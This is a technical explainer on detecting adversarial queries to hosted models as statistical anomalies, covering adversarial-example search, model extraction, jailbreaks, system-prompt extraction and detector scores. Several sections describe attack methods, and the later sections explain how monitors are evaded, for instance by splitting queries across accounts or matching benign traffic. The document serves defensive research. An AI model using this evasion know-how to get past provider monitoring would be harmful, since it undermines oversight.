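# Detecting adversarial queries as anomalies: the framework and its statistical tests

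## Queries, attackers and what the provider can observe

Companies that run machine-learning models as online services receive a steady stream of inputs from strangers. Most of these people want a photograph labelled or a question answered, but a few are attackers who want to find a picture the model misclassifies, copy the model, or get it to break its rules. An adversarial query is an input sent as part of such an attack, whether or not it looks odd by itself. Benign traffic consists of queries from ordinary users with no attack in progress. Anomaly detection is one way to separate the two. The provider stores past queries that it assumes to be benign (the benign reference set), works out what such traffic usually looks like, and raises an alarm when new queries differ from it too much. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no examples of attacks, since the next attack may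 not resemble any the provider has recorded.

How well this can work depends on what attackers have to send and on what the provider gets to look at.

### The hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. A user opens an account, sends an input, usually pays per query, and gets an answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes interfaces that allow only input and output. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay private.

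Answers differ in how much information they reveal. An image classifier may return a bare label ("dog") or a confidence score for each possible label ("dog 0.81, wolf 0.15"). A language model returns text, sometimes with each word's probability.

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, uses the term black-box for attacks by someone who can query a model but knows little or nothing else about it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can develop an attack entirely on their own hardware. A black-box attacker usually has to query the provider's model, and every query is recorded in the logs that query monitoring depends on.

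### Searching for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an altered version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example for a classifier f if the distance between x′ and x is below some small bound ε and f(x′) differs from f(x). For instance, an attacker changes the pixels of a dog photograph by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier returns "cat".

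An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes push the model towards the error. Without the weights, the attacker has to find those changes by trial, sending slightly different versions of the picture and watching the answers. Chen and colleagues argue that these queries cluster together because each step of the search is small, and because a bare label carries so little information that the attacker must sample many points around the current picture to learn which way to move. The provider therefore sees a long run of near-duplicates, perhaps thousands of versions of the same picture of a dog.

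Attacks seem to need fewer queries than they used to, which is a problem for a defender who hopes to detect them by counting near-duplicates. In 2019, Chen and colleagues ran two known label-only attacks against a classifier of small colour images and counted an average of 14,720 queries per success for one and 325,200 for the other. By 2025, NIST reported that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares attacks under a limit of 50 queries, and also tests its method on four commercial image-labelling services. These figures are not directly comparable. For example, the 2019 attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, while the 2026 tables report attacks that accept any wrong label, which is easier.

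### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker sends many inputs to a model, records the answers, and trains another model on the pairs. When the target is a language model, this is also called a distillation attack. Suppose a company wants a cheap model that is good at school mathematics. It sends thousands of problems to a strong hosted model and trains its own small model on the worked solutions. NIST reports that an exact copy is impossible, but the small model may solve such problems about as well as the hosted one. The attacker may also use the copy to prepare other attacks, because they have white-box access to it.

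Attackers use the recorded answers as training data, so they need many of them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used 3,000 queries from each simulated campaign to train a small model and measured how much it improved at school mathematics. Real campaigns can be far bigger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

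If anything reveals an extraction attack, it is the mix of topics across its queries. Each query may look ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that extraction methods draw on encyclopaedia-like text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions, all of which ordinary users might send. Near-duplicates are not a useful sign either, since asking the same question again adds little to a training set. But if 2% of a chat service's traffic normally concerns school mathematics, a group of accounts that asks about little else has an unusual mix. To detect this, the provider has to judge a batch of queries together. Such a batch is called a window, and it may hold the queries of one account, of several, or of the whole service over some period.

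### Probing a language model

Providers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the refusal. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits such a prompt into an exploit, the wording that defeats the refusal, and a payload, the forbidden request itself. The exploit might be a long role-play about a character who has no rules, with a gap at the end for the payload.

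Other attackers want the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation. It may contain trade secrets or security rules. A crude attack asks the model to print its instructions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual one, in which a user asks a chatbot about its guidelines and later requests their exact wording. Either question could come from a customer seeking clarification.

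Both kinds of probing tend to take many queries because the attacker does not know which wording will work. When an attempt fails, the attacker reads the refusal and rewords the query. Software can run this loop without a person. NIST describes set-ups in which one model writes the prompts, the target answers them and a third component judges the answers.

This leaves looser repetition, such as one template with different payloads or one aim in several wordings. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents an open-source filter for language-model applications, describes common jailbreak techniques as "often explicit, repetitive, and pattern-rich". That is encouraging for defenders, but the claim covers only common techniques. Nayan and colleagues warn that successive queries in an attack on a system prompt need not stay similar in meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot through conversation can change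 the subject, whereas an image attacker who works from labels has a strong reason to stay close to the current picture.

### Attacks that need only one query

Some attacks skip the search, or at least the provider never sees it.

Attackers can reuse jailbreaks that other people developed. Piet and colleagues took many of their examples from JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded exploits with a marked gap for the payload and voted on which ones worked. Someone who copies an exploit from such a site and fills the gap sends only one query, because the trial and error happened earlier, in other people's accounts. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild are reusable in this way. Extracting a hidden prompt can take nearly as few queries. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of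 model and dataset.

An attacker can also build an adversarial example offline. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the same task, uses full access to its weights to find an adversarial example, and sends the finished picture to the real target. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. Researchers call this a zero-query attack because the search sends no queries to the target, although the attacker must still submit the finished picture. Chen and colleagues state that monitoring a sequence of queries cannot detect such an attack, and they propose pairing monitoring with a classifier trained to withstand examples built on other models.

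A lone adversarial query can look unusual, so a detector that scores queries one at a time has some chance of catching it. A popular exploit also comes from many users, so the service receives it repeatedly even though each account sends it only once.

### What the provider can see

The provider can observe each query's content, order, and arrival time, the account that sent it, and its own model's outputs. Khilar adds network, payment, and device data, which may link several accounts to one person unless a determined attacker removes those signals.

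For some attacks, the model's outputs are the most direct evidence available. A provider knows its own system prompt, so it can check whether an answer repeats passages from it. Some detectors, however, don't use outputs. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, analyses the text and order of queries within a session but not the responses, so it can detect behaviour associated with extraction but cannot determine whether anything has leaked.

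Stored queries take up space and may contain private material. Chen and colleagues keep each user's queries only for a limited period and in compressed form.

The provider does not see what attackers compute on their own machines, who is behind an account, or why anyone sent a query. Not knowing the purpose of a query makes attacks hard to identify. Ordinary users also paste templates and concentrate on the same topics, as Khilar found in real chat traffic, so none of the traces above proves an attack.

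### Turning queries into distances

Calling a query "near-duplicate" or "unusual" requires a measure of distance, and the distance between raw inputs is a poor one. Chen and colleagues work with images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to every number brightens the picture a little without changing its content, but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77, in the straight-line distance defined below. Text has a similar problem because two questions can have the same meaning with hardly a word in common.

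Detectors therefore usually compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a query. A neural network called an encoder produces embeddings so that similar queries get similar lists. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder that turns each image into 256 numbers, using pairs of images. For two versions of the same picture, the training penalty was the squared distance between their embeddings, which taught the encoder to bring them together. For two different pictures, the penalty applied only when their embeddings were closer than a set margin (√10, about 3.2), which taught it to keep them at least that far apart.

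The straight-line distance between two such lists is the Euclidean distance. For lists u and v with n numbers each:

d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²]

Imagine an encoder that gives only two numbers per query:

- "What is the capital of France?" → (1.0, 2.0)
- "Which city is France's capital?" → (1.3, 2.4)
- "Write a function that sorts a list." → (4.0, 6.0)

The two questions about France differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so their distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The capital question in its original wording and the programming request differ by 3 and 4, so their distance is √(9 + 16) = 5, ten times as far. The calculation works the same way with 256 numbers.

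For text, many systems use cosine similarity instead, as Nayan and colleagues do. It depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. If every embedding has length 1, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

A detector turns such distances into an anomaly score, a number that grows as a query or window departs from benign traffic, and flags whatever scores above a threshold. To find out how good it is, researchers run it on traffic whose origin they know and count four outcomes. Here is an invented test on 2,050 windows:

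| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benign windows | 20 | 1,980 |
| Attack windows | 45 | 5 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign windows that the detector flags, here 20 out of 2,000, or 1%. Many papers call it the false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of attack windows that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the true-positive rate, and statisticians, who treat "this is benign traffic" as the null hypothesis, call it power. Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses. Piet and colleagues, whose main detector learns from labelled jailbreaks as well as benign traffic, cut this rate from 4% to 0.3% by retraining the detector every week, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This raised the detection rate from 96% to 99.7%.

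The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, and vice versa, because a detector that flags every query has a detection rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

The unit of the false alarm rate also matters. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would trigger an alarm, and in their scheme an alarm closes the user's account. At the same rate per query, a service with a million benign queries a day would have about 1,000 false alarms a day. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

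## Detection as a test against ordinary traffic

A statistician would treat the search for adversarial queries as a hypothesis test, which measures how badly the data fit a stated assumption. Liu and colleagues frame the monitoring of language-model traffic as such a test, and the same framework applies to other anomaly detectors with small changes.

### The test

Assume that benign queries are random draws from a probability distribution P_b. Nobody knows P_b, but the benign reference set is a sample from it. Attack queries are draws from another distribution, P_a, and the provider has no sample of those. Liu and colleagues describe a window that contains an attack as a mixture:

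(1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a

Here ρ is the fraction of queries in the window that are attack queries. If an account sends only attack queries, ρ is 1. If the attacker adds ordinary questions as cover, or if the window pools many accounts, ρ may be 0.05 or less.

The null hypothesis is that a window T comes from P_b. The detector computes an anomaly score s(T) and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The aim is the highest possible detection rate,

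Pr[s(T) > τ | T comes from (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a],

among detectors that keep the false-alarm rate within a limit α:

Pr[s(T) > τ | T comes from P_b] ≤ α.

The provider can check whether the limit holds on benign windows it did not use to choose τ. It cannot calculate the detection rate, because that depends on ρ and P_a. Benign data are enough to set the threshold, but the provider can estimate how many attacks get through only by testing the detector on attacks it already knows.

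In the chat service from the previous section, 2% of benign queries concern school mathematics. If 80% of an attacker's queries do, and the attacker sends 5% of the queries in a window, the expected share of mathematics is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%. A window of 100 queries would then contain about six mathematics queries instead of two, and roughly 1.5% of benign windows would contain six or more by chance. A window of 1,500 would contain about 88 instead of 30, which would almost never happen by chance. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect with their detector, which compares batches of embeddings using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. On five pairings of attack and benign data, with an attacker's share of 5%, it flagged 1.2% of attack windows with 100 queries and 74.4% of those with 1,500.

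If attack queries get into the benign reference set and make up 10% of it, a window that is also 10% attack queries looks normal, while a clean window looks anomalous. When Liu and colleagues contaminated the reference set to this degree, their detector flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows with 10% attack queries.

The test assumes that a benign window is a random draw from P_b, which is rarely true of a window from a single account. A law student asks mostly about law, so her queries would be a very improbable sample of the whole service's traffic, and a detector that tests the null hypothesis literally will flag her. The provider would do better to compare each account's behavior with that of past accounts, including those with narrow interests. Liu and colleagues drew their benign test windows from the same collections of queries as the reference set, so their 0.3% false-alarm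 rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag real customers like her.

### Four choices

The test does not specify the unit that the detector judges, the representation of the queries, the score, or the calibration data, which is the benign traffic the provider uses to set the threshold.

The smallest unit is a single query. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) discusses a popular method for testing single queries to image classifiers. The method represents an image by the probabilities that the classifier gives to each label, and the anomaly score is high when the largest probability is low. A photograph that the classifier labels "dog" with probability 0.98 passes, while one whose most likely label has probability 0.35 may be flagged. Images like those in the classifier's training set are suitable calibration data.

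Chen and colleagues judge an account by comparing each new picture with the account's history. They represent the picture by the embedding described earlier, and the score depends on its average distance to the most similar pictures in that history. A small distance is suspicious here. They calibrate the test on ordinary images in random order.

Liu and colleagues test a window of queries, which may come from several accounts. They represent the text as sentence embeddings, score the window by its discrepancy from samples of the reference set, and calibrate the test by comparing benign batches with one another.

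A detector can also examine queries from all users together. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives the example of Blacklight, which turns queries into hashes (short codes computed from their content) and looks for close matches across all accounts. The calibration data for such a detector should cover many users, because strangers may innocently upload the same popular picture.

The unit a detector judges, such as a query or an account, determines which attacks it can detect. An attacker who divides a search among many accounts leaves only a few near-duplicate queries in each, which weakens an account-level detector much more than Blacklight. Judging single queries works badly against model extraction. Liu and colleagues tested two existing methods on individual extraction queries and found AUROCs of 49.5% and 70.1%. AUROC is the probability that a random attack query scores higher than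 a random benign one, and guessing gives 50%.

A poor representation can also hide an attack. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs, which were not in its training data, from its internal features. A standard distance score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

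Scores do not transfer easily between kinds of model either. Rashid and Such study malware classifiers, which represent a program as a list of ones and zeros showing which features it has. An attacker cannot change such a feature slightly, as they could a pixel, so they copy features from harmless programs instead. Rashid and Such found that earlier detectors, built for other kinds of data, were much less effective for malware classifiers.

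### Anomaly detectors and trained classifiers

A provider that has recorded many attacks can train a classifier on them, as Piet and colleagues did with jailbreaks. The classifier learns what separates attacks from benign queries, so its score relates directly to harm. A request for a poem in Latin is rare, and an anomaly detector measures only that rarity. The classifier should give the request a low score because it doesn't resemble any recorded jailbreak.

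The classifier has learned only from attacks that somebody has already noticed, so it may label a new kind of attack benign. This is presumably part of why weekly retraining helped Piet and colleagues so much. An anomaly detector may catch the new attack on its first day, provided the attack differs from benign traffic in a way that the score measures.

Rashid and Such combine the two methods. Their detector, MalProtect, computes several anomaly scores from the recent queries of all users, including one based on the distances between queries and one from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its inputs and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A separate model learns how to weight the scores. They report that MalProtect cut by more than 80% the rate at which attackers got malware past the classifier. However, learning the weights normally requires examples of attacks,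 so the combination loses some of anomaly detection's advantage of not relying on known attacks.

### Whether unusual traffic is hostile

An alarm from an anomaly detector means that the traffic would be improbable if it came from P_b. A provider who treats the alarm as a sign of an attack assumes that attacks are unusual and that most unusual traffic comes from attacks. Either assumption could hold without the other. The detector misses attacks that look ordinary, and most of its alarms are false if harmless traffic often looks strange.

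The idea comes from computer security. In 1987 Dorothy Denning proposed finding intruders by their abnormal use of a system, on the grounds that exploiting its weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, accept that this may have been right for single computers at the time but doubt it holds for networks. They cite a 1990 study of a university department's network in which none of the anomalies was malicious. They came from a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. In a 2005 study, only four of eight classes of network anomaly were potential attacks.

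Attacks can be common. On one day at a US national laboratory, 138 outside machines scanning for targets made about eight million attempts to connect, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If scanning counts as an attack, attacks were a normal part of that laboratory's traffic. Jailbreaks could become similarly common on a chat service if thousands of people pasted the same one from a website.

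Model providers also receive benign traffic that is hard to tell from an attack. Suppose a customer compares several language models by sending each one 5,000 school mathematics problems in an identical template. These queries have the same narrow mix of topics as a distillation attack, and they may even be the same problems. The provider can't see whether the sender marks the answers or trains a model on them. If the queries are identical, a better score would not help, and the provider would have to look at other evidence, such as who the customer is.

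A product launch can show up in the overall traffic rather than in individual accounts. If the service begins to accept photographs of homework, thousands of accounts change their behaviour in the same week. Each account may look unremarkable beside the others, but the combined traffic no longer matches last month's reference set. The detector would correctly flag a change in the distribution, and the provider would know that the launch caused it.

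Security researchers are harder to classify. Someone who tests a model's refusals sends real jailbreaks, perhaps hundreds of them, and a detector that flags them is working correctly. Whether those flags count as false alarms depends on whether the provider allows such testing. Gates and Taylor make the same point about file-sharing, which a military network might treat as malicious and a university as normal. Two providers with different policies could therefore run the same detector on the same traffic and report different false-alarm rates.

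These three cases count against the assumption that unusual traffic is mostly attack. The other assumption is weakened by attackers who send ordinary-looking questions. A batch may still reveal an attack that single queries do not, as with the concentration on mathematics above. But if the attacker's queries also have the same mix as everyone else's, then P_a equals P_b, the mixture equals P_b whatever the value of ρ, and every detector flags attack windows at the same rate as benign ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is also 1%, however much data the detector has. Such an attacker also has to give up whatever advantage came from choosing queries for the attack.

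### What carries over from intrusion detection

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection for networks, but few organisations relied on it. Sommer and Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen before than activity unlike any of it. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if its examples cover ordinary traffic almost completely. Sommer and Paxson concluded that anomaly detection suits variants of known activity better than novel attacks.

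This seems to carry over well to hosted models. Chen and colleagues' detector does not depend on a particular search method, but they chose its score to measure near-duplicates, which they knew such searches produce. It can catch a new search algorithm because the new algorithm also produces near-duplicates. Flagging any kind of unusual query is a much more ambitious goal.

The practical problems of network anomaly detection carry over too. Gates and Taylor list nine common assumptions in that field, including that attack-free training data are available, that traffic stays the same over time, and that administrators have time to investigate alarms. A model provider has reason to doubt all three. Real logs may contain undetected attacks, and launches and trends change what people ask. Axelsson (1999) had already argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion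 Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in such systems.

A model provider has some advantages over a network operator. Many attacks on models take thousands of queries, whereas some network break-ins take only a few packets. The provider also has the full text of each query, while a network operator often sees only fragments of an exchange between other people's machines.

### What is lost when the attack is unknown

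If the provider did know P_a, it could use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a query x is under attack and under benign traffic:

Λ(x) = P_a(x) / P_b(x)

A classical theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that flagging the queries with the highest Λ gives the best detection rate available at a given false-alarm rate. Here is an invented service with four kinds of query and two possible attackers:

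| Kind of query | Benign traffic | Attacker copying mathematical skill | Attacker trying jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| School mathematics | 2% | 80% | 0% |
| Role-play | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| Poems in Latin | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of 2% per query. The ratio for mathematics is 80/2 = 40 against the first attacker, far above the others, so the best detector flags all mathematics. It catches 80% of the first attacker's queries but none of the second's. The best detector against the second attacker flags all role-play and misses the first attacker. To catch 80% of both, the provider would have to flag 4% of benign traffic, twice the limit. No single score is therefore best against every attack in this example.

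A provider that knows only the benign column might flag the rarest queries first. It would start with the Latin poems, which would use up half of its allowance and catch no attackers. With the other half, it could flag half of the mathematics queries, for a detection rate of 40% against the first attacker and zero against the second. *A Likelihood Ratio Detector for Identifying Within-Perimeter Computer Network Attacks* (2016) describes the same problem in company networks: many detectors ignore how an attacker would plausibly behave, so they raise many false alarms about unusual but benign activity. It proposes starting from an explicit model of the attacker instead.

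If the queries in a window are independent, the ratio for the window is the product of the ratios for each query. Each query's ratio is the mixture divided by P_b, which equals 1 − ρ + ρΛ(x). With ρ = 0.05 and the first attacker, a mathematics query contributes 0.95 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 and an everyday question about 0.96. A window with six mathematics queries and 94 everyday ones is then about 15 times as probable under the attack mixture as under benign traffic. A window with two mathematics queries and 98 everyday ones is only about 0.17 times as probable. This calculation correctly combines weak evidence from many queries, but it requires ρ and P_a, which the provider doesn't have.

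Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect estimate of P_b, the density of ordinary data around an input, need not identify anomalies, because density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose that 20% of benign queries have 10 to 20 words and 30% have 100 to 200. The densities are then 2% and 0.3% per word of length, so a query of 150 words looks more anomalous than one of 15. On a logarithmic scale, each range spans one doubling of length, so the densities are 20% and 30% per doubling, and the shorter query looks more anomalous. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies P_a and P_b by the same factor, which cancels.

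Li and colleagues found that detection in image networks similarly depended on the unknown outliers. They kept only the directions in a network's feature space that made a given collection of outliers easiest to detect, and the AUROC of a standard distance score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use those outliers to choose the directions. For one of the networks, they also tested the directions chosen for one collection on two others, textures and wildlife photographs, and detection got worse. These outliers were natural pictures, not attacks, but there is no obvious reason why attacks would be more alike.

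A provider may not know whether an attack will fall above or below the normal range. Liu and colleagues adapted an older detector, SEAT, which looks for similar pairs among an account's queries. When it flagged deviations in only one direction, it caught 33.9% of attack windows, averaged over several values of the attacker's share. Flagging deviations in both directions raised this average to 78.2%, but also raised false alarms from 7% to 13%.

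*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses learning theory to prove that no algorithm can learn to detect data from unknown distributions with guaranteed performance for every possible combination of distributions. Any guarantee therefore requires assumptions about the ordinary data and the outliers.

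## How far a single query lies from ordinary ones

A detector that judges single queries needs a score for how unusual each one is. The obvious score, straight-line distance from the average benign query, gives equal weight to every number, or feature, in an embedding. But benign queries may vary widely in one feature and hardly at all in another, so a deviation of 2 can be ordinary in the first and very strange in the second.

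### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the usual spread of benign queries in the same direction. Let μ be the mean of the benign embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The squared distance of a query with embedding x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

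If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adding up the results. Suppose an encoder produces two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. One query deviates from the mean by (2, 1) and another by (1, 2). Both lie √5, or about 2.24, from the mean in a straight line, but their squared Mahalanobis distances differ:

- (2, 1): 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 1 + 4 = 5
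- (1, 2): 1²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25

If benign embeddings follow a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve in two directions), the share of them at a distance of D or more is e^(−D²/2). That share is about 0.08 (one benign query in 12) for the query at (2, 1) and about 0.0003 (one in 3,400) for the query at (1, 2). A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag only the query at (1, 2).

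The correction makes a large difference on real text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Straight-line distance from the safe mean separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance achieved 0.944.

Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. An embedding of 384 numbers has 73,920 different variances and covariances, and with fewer than 385 benign queries the estimated matrix has no inverse. *TrajGuard* (2026) presents a detector that follows a language model's internal states while it writes. To deal with this shortage of data, it first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. It then shrinks the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one to make the inverse more stable.

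A provider can also use more than one mean. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) computes one mean for known safe prompts and another for known unsafe prompts, with a shared Σ, and takes the distance to the closer mean. Its outliers are prompts that resemble neither group. A familiar jailbreak is therefore not an outlier, so a classifier trained on such prompts has to catch it.

A detector can use the same distance to judge whole windows, but Liu and colleagues found that this flagged 14.2% of benign windows, compared with 0.3% for their own method.

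### Comparing a query with its neighbours

The mean is a poor summary of benign traffic that falls into separate groups. If half of a service's queries are about recipes, at −10 on some feature, and half are about programming, at +10, the mean is 0. A query at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though it is unlike any query the service has received.

The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by comparing the query with individual members of the benign reference set. If b₁ to bₖ are the k stored queries closest to x, the score is

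s(x) = [d(x, b₁) + … + d(x, bₖ)] / k

Some detectors use only the distance to the kth neighbour. Either way, a query is outlying if the provider has few similar ones on record, and the query at 0 scores about 10. Both methods require the provider to store the embeddings and search them for every new query. If k is small, one undetected attack query in the reference set can also make its copies look normal.

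Kernel density counts all n stored queries but gives the close ones much more weight:

p(x) = (1/n) Σ exp[−d(x, bᵢ)² / σ²]

Σ is a sum over the stored queries, and the width σ sets how quickly a stored query's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a stored query at distance 1 contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3 contributes 0.0001. An outlier is a query with a low p(x), which means few stored queries lie near it. Statisticians multiply the formula by a constant to make it a proper density, but this doesn't change which queries rank lowest.

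Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, ignores how far away the neighbours are and looks at how their number grows with distance. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points. In a three-dimensional cloud, doubling the radius takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals how many directions the data spread out in around x. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

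LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The LID estimate is 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and 9.1 for three at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes neither estimate. A high LID suggests that x lies off the surface containing the ordinary data, so that all its neighbours are about equally far away. Estimates from three neighbours are very noisy, so practical detectors use more.

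### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, the compress-and-rebuild network mentioned earlier in connection with MalProtect, gives another score. If g(x) is the rebuilt version of x, the reconstruction error is

s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖²

the squared straight-line distance between the two. An input is outlying if it contains patterns that the network did not need for benign data. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a jailbreak detector called JailDAM works in this way.

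PCA can do the same job without a neural network. In the two-feature example, a very simple compressor would keep the feature with variance 4 and replace the other with its mean. The query at (2, 1) would then have an error of 1 and the one at (1, 2) an error of 4, so the errors rank the two queries in the same order as Mahalanobis distance. But a query at (20, 0) would have an error of zero, even though it lies ten standard deviations from the mean, because the compressor reproduces the first feature perfectly however extreme it is.

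### Why the densest point is not typical

Classifying a query as normal if it lies where benign data are densest mostly works with two features but fails badly with hundreds.

In a standard Gaussian with 384 dimensions, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a random point from the centre is the sum of 384 squared deviations, each equal to 1 on average, so it is about 384. The distance is therefore about √384 = 19.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and nearly all points lie in a thin shell between about 17 and 22 from the centre.

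The density is nevertheless highest at the centre, where it is e^192 (about 10^83) times as high as in the shell. No points turn up near the centre because that region has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 384 dimensions divides its volume by 2^384, or about 10^115, which more than cancels the gain in density. The chance that a random point lies within 9.8 of the centre is less than one in 10^50.

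A detector that flags only low density, or only large Mahalanobis distances, would pass a query at the exact centre as the most ordinary one possible. The squared distance of 16.25 in the earlier example was suspiciously large in two dimensions, but in 384 dimensions it would be far too small for an ordinary query.

A typicality score deals with this by comparing a query's density with the usual density of benign data. If H is the average of −ln p(x) over benign data, the score is |−ln p(x) − H|, which is large when the density is either too low or too high. For the standard Gaussian, a simpler version is the gap between 19.6 and the point's distance from the centre.

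Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, but Ganguly and colleagues found the same kind of shell. They measured how far 10,000 safe embeddings, each with 1,024 numbers, lay from their mean, and the distances closely followed the distribution expected for a Gaussian. The shell can't be perfectly round, because Mahalanobis and straight-line distance ranked the toxic texts differently.

This problem adds to the one Le Lan and Dinh described, in which density changes with the units of measurement. Neither problem rules out density-based scores, but because of them a provider should check which scores benign queries get, at both ends of the range.

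### The image detectors of 2017 and 2018

Researchers first used several of these scores in AI security to detect adversarial images. They expected a dog photograph that a classifier labels "cat" to look unusual beside real cat photographs, if not in its pixels then in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues applied kernel density to the last hidden layer, comparing each image with training images from the class the classifier had assigned it. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, and Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

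Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018), in *When Not to Classify*, looked for model extraction. They pointed out that an early extraction attack sent random inputs, which look nothing like any of the classifier's categories, so even ten such queries would be easy to detect as extreme outliers. They therefore worked on a harder case, in which the attacker starts from a few real images and alters them. Their score compares the classifier's probabilities with those from density models of its activations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of disagreement between two sets of probabilities. If the classifier gives "7" a probability of 0.95 and "1" a probability of 0.05, while the density models give them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 2.4. It would be zero if the probabilities matched.

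This score reached an AUROC of about 0.95 when averaged over a batch of queries. Flagging a batch when any small group within it looked suspicious worked better. However, Wang and colleagues used only MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also tested only the later stages of the attack, when adversarial examples built on the copied model already succeeded about 80% of the time.

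By then, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had cast serious doubt on the whole approach. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they re-tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, those who knew everything about it, and those who knew the method but not the trained detector.

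Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against attackers who did not know about them, mainly because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector that caught 99% of simple attacks caught 81% of stronger ones, and only with a false-alarm rate of 28%. None withstood attackers with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

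On CIFAR-10, adversarial images had a higher kernel density than their originals in 80% of cases, so the score made them look more ordinary, not less. On MNIST, the score worked against attackers unaware of it. Attackers who knew about it could still evade it, but they had to change the image nearly twice as much on average (a straight-line distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05), enough for people to start noticing.

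A PCA detector appeared to work on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them slightly. The zero borders are a quirk of the dataset, and on CIFAR-10 the difference between adversarial and ordinary images vanished.

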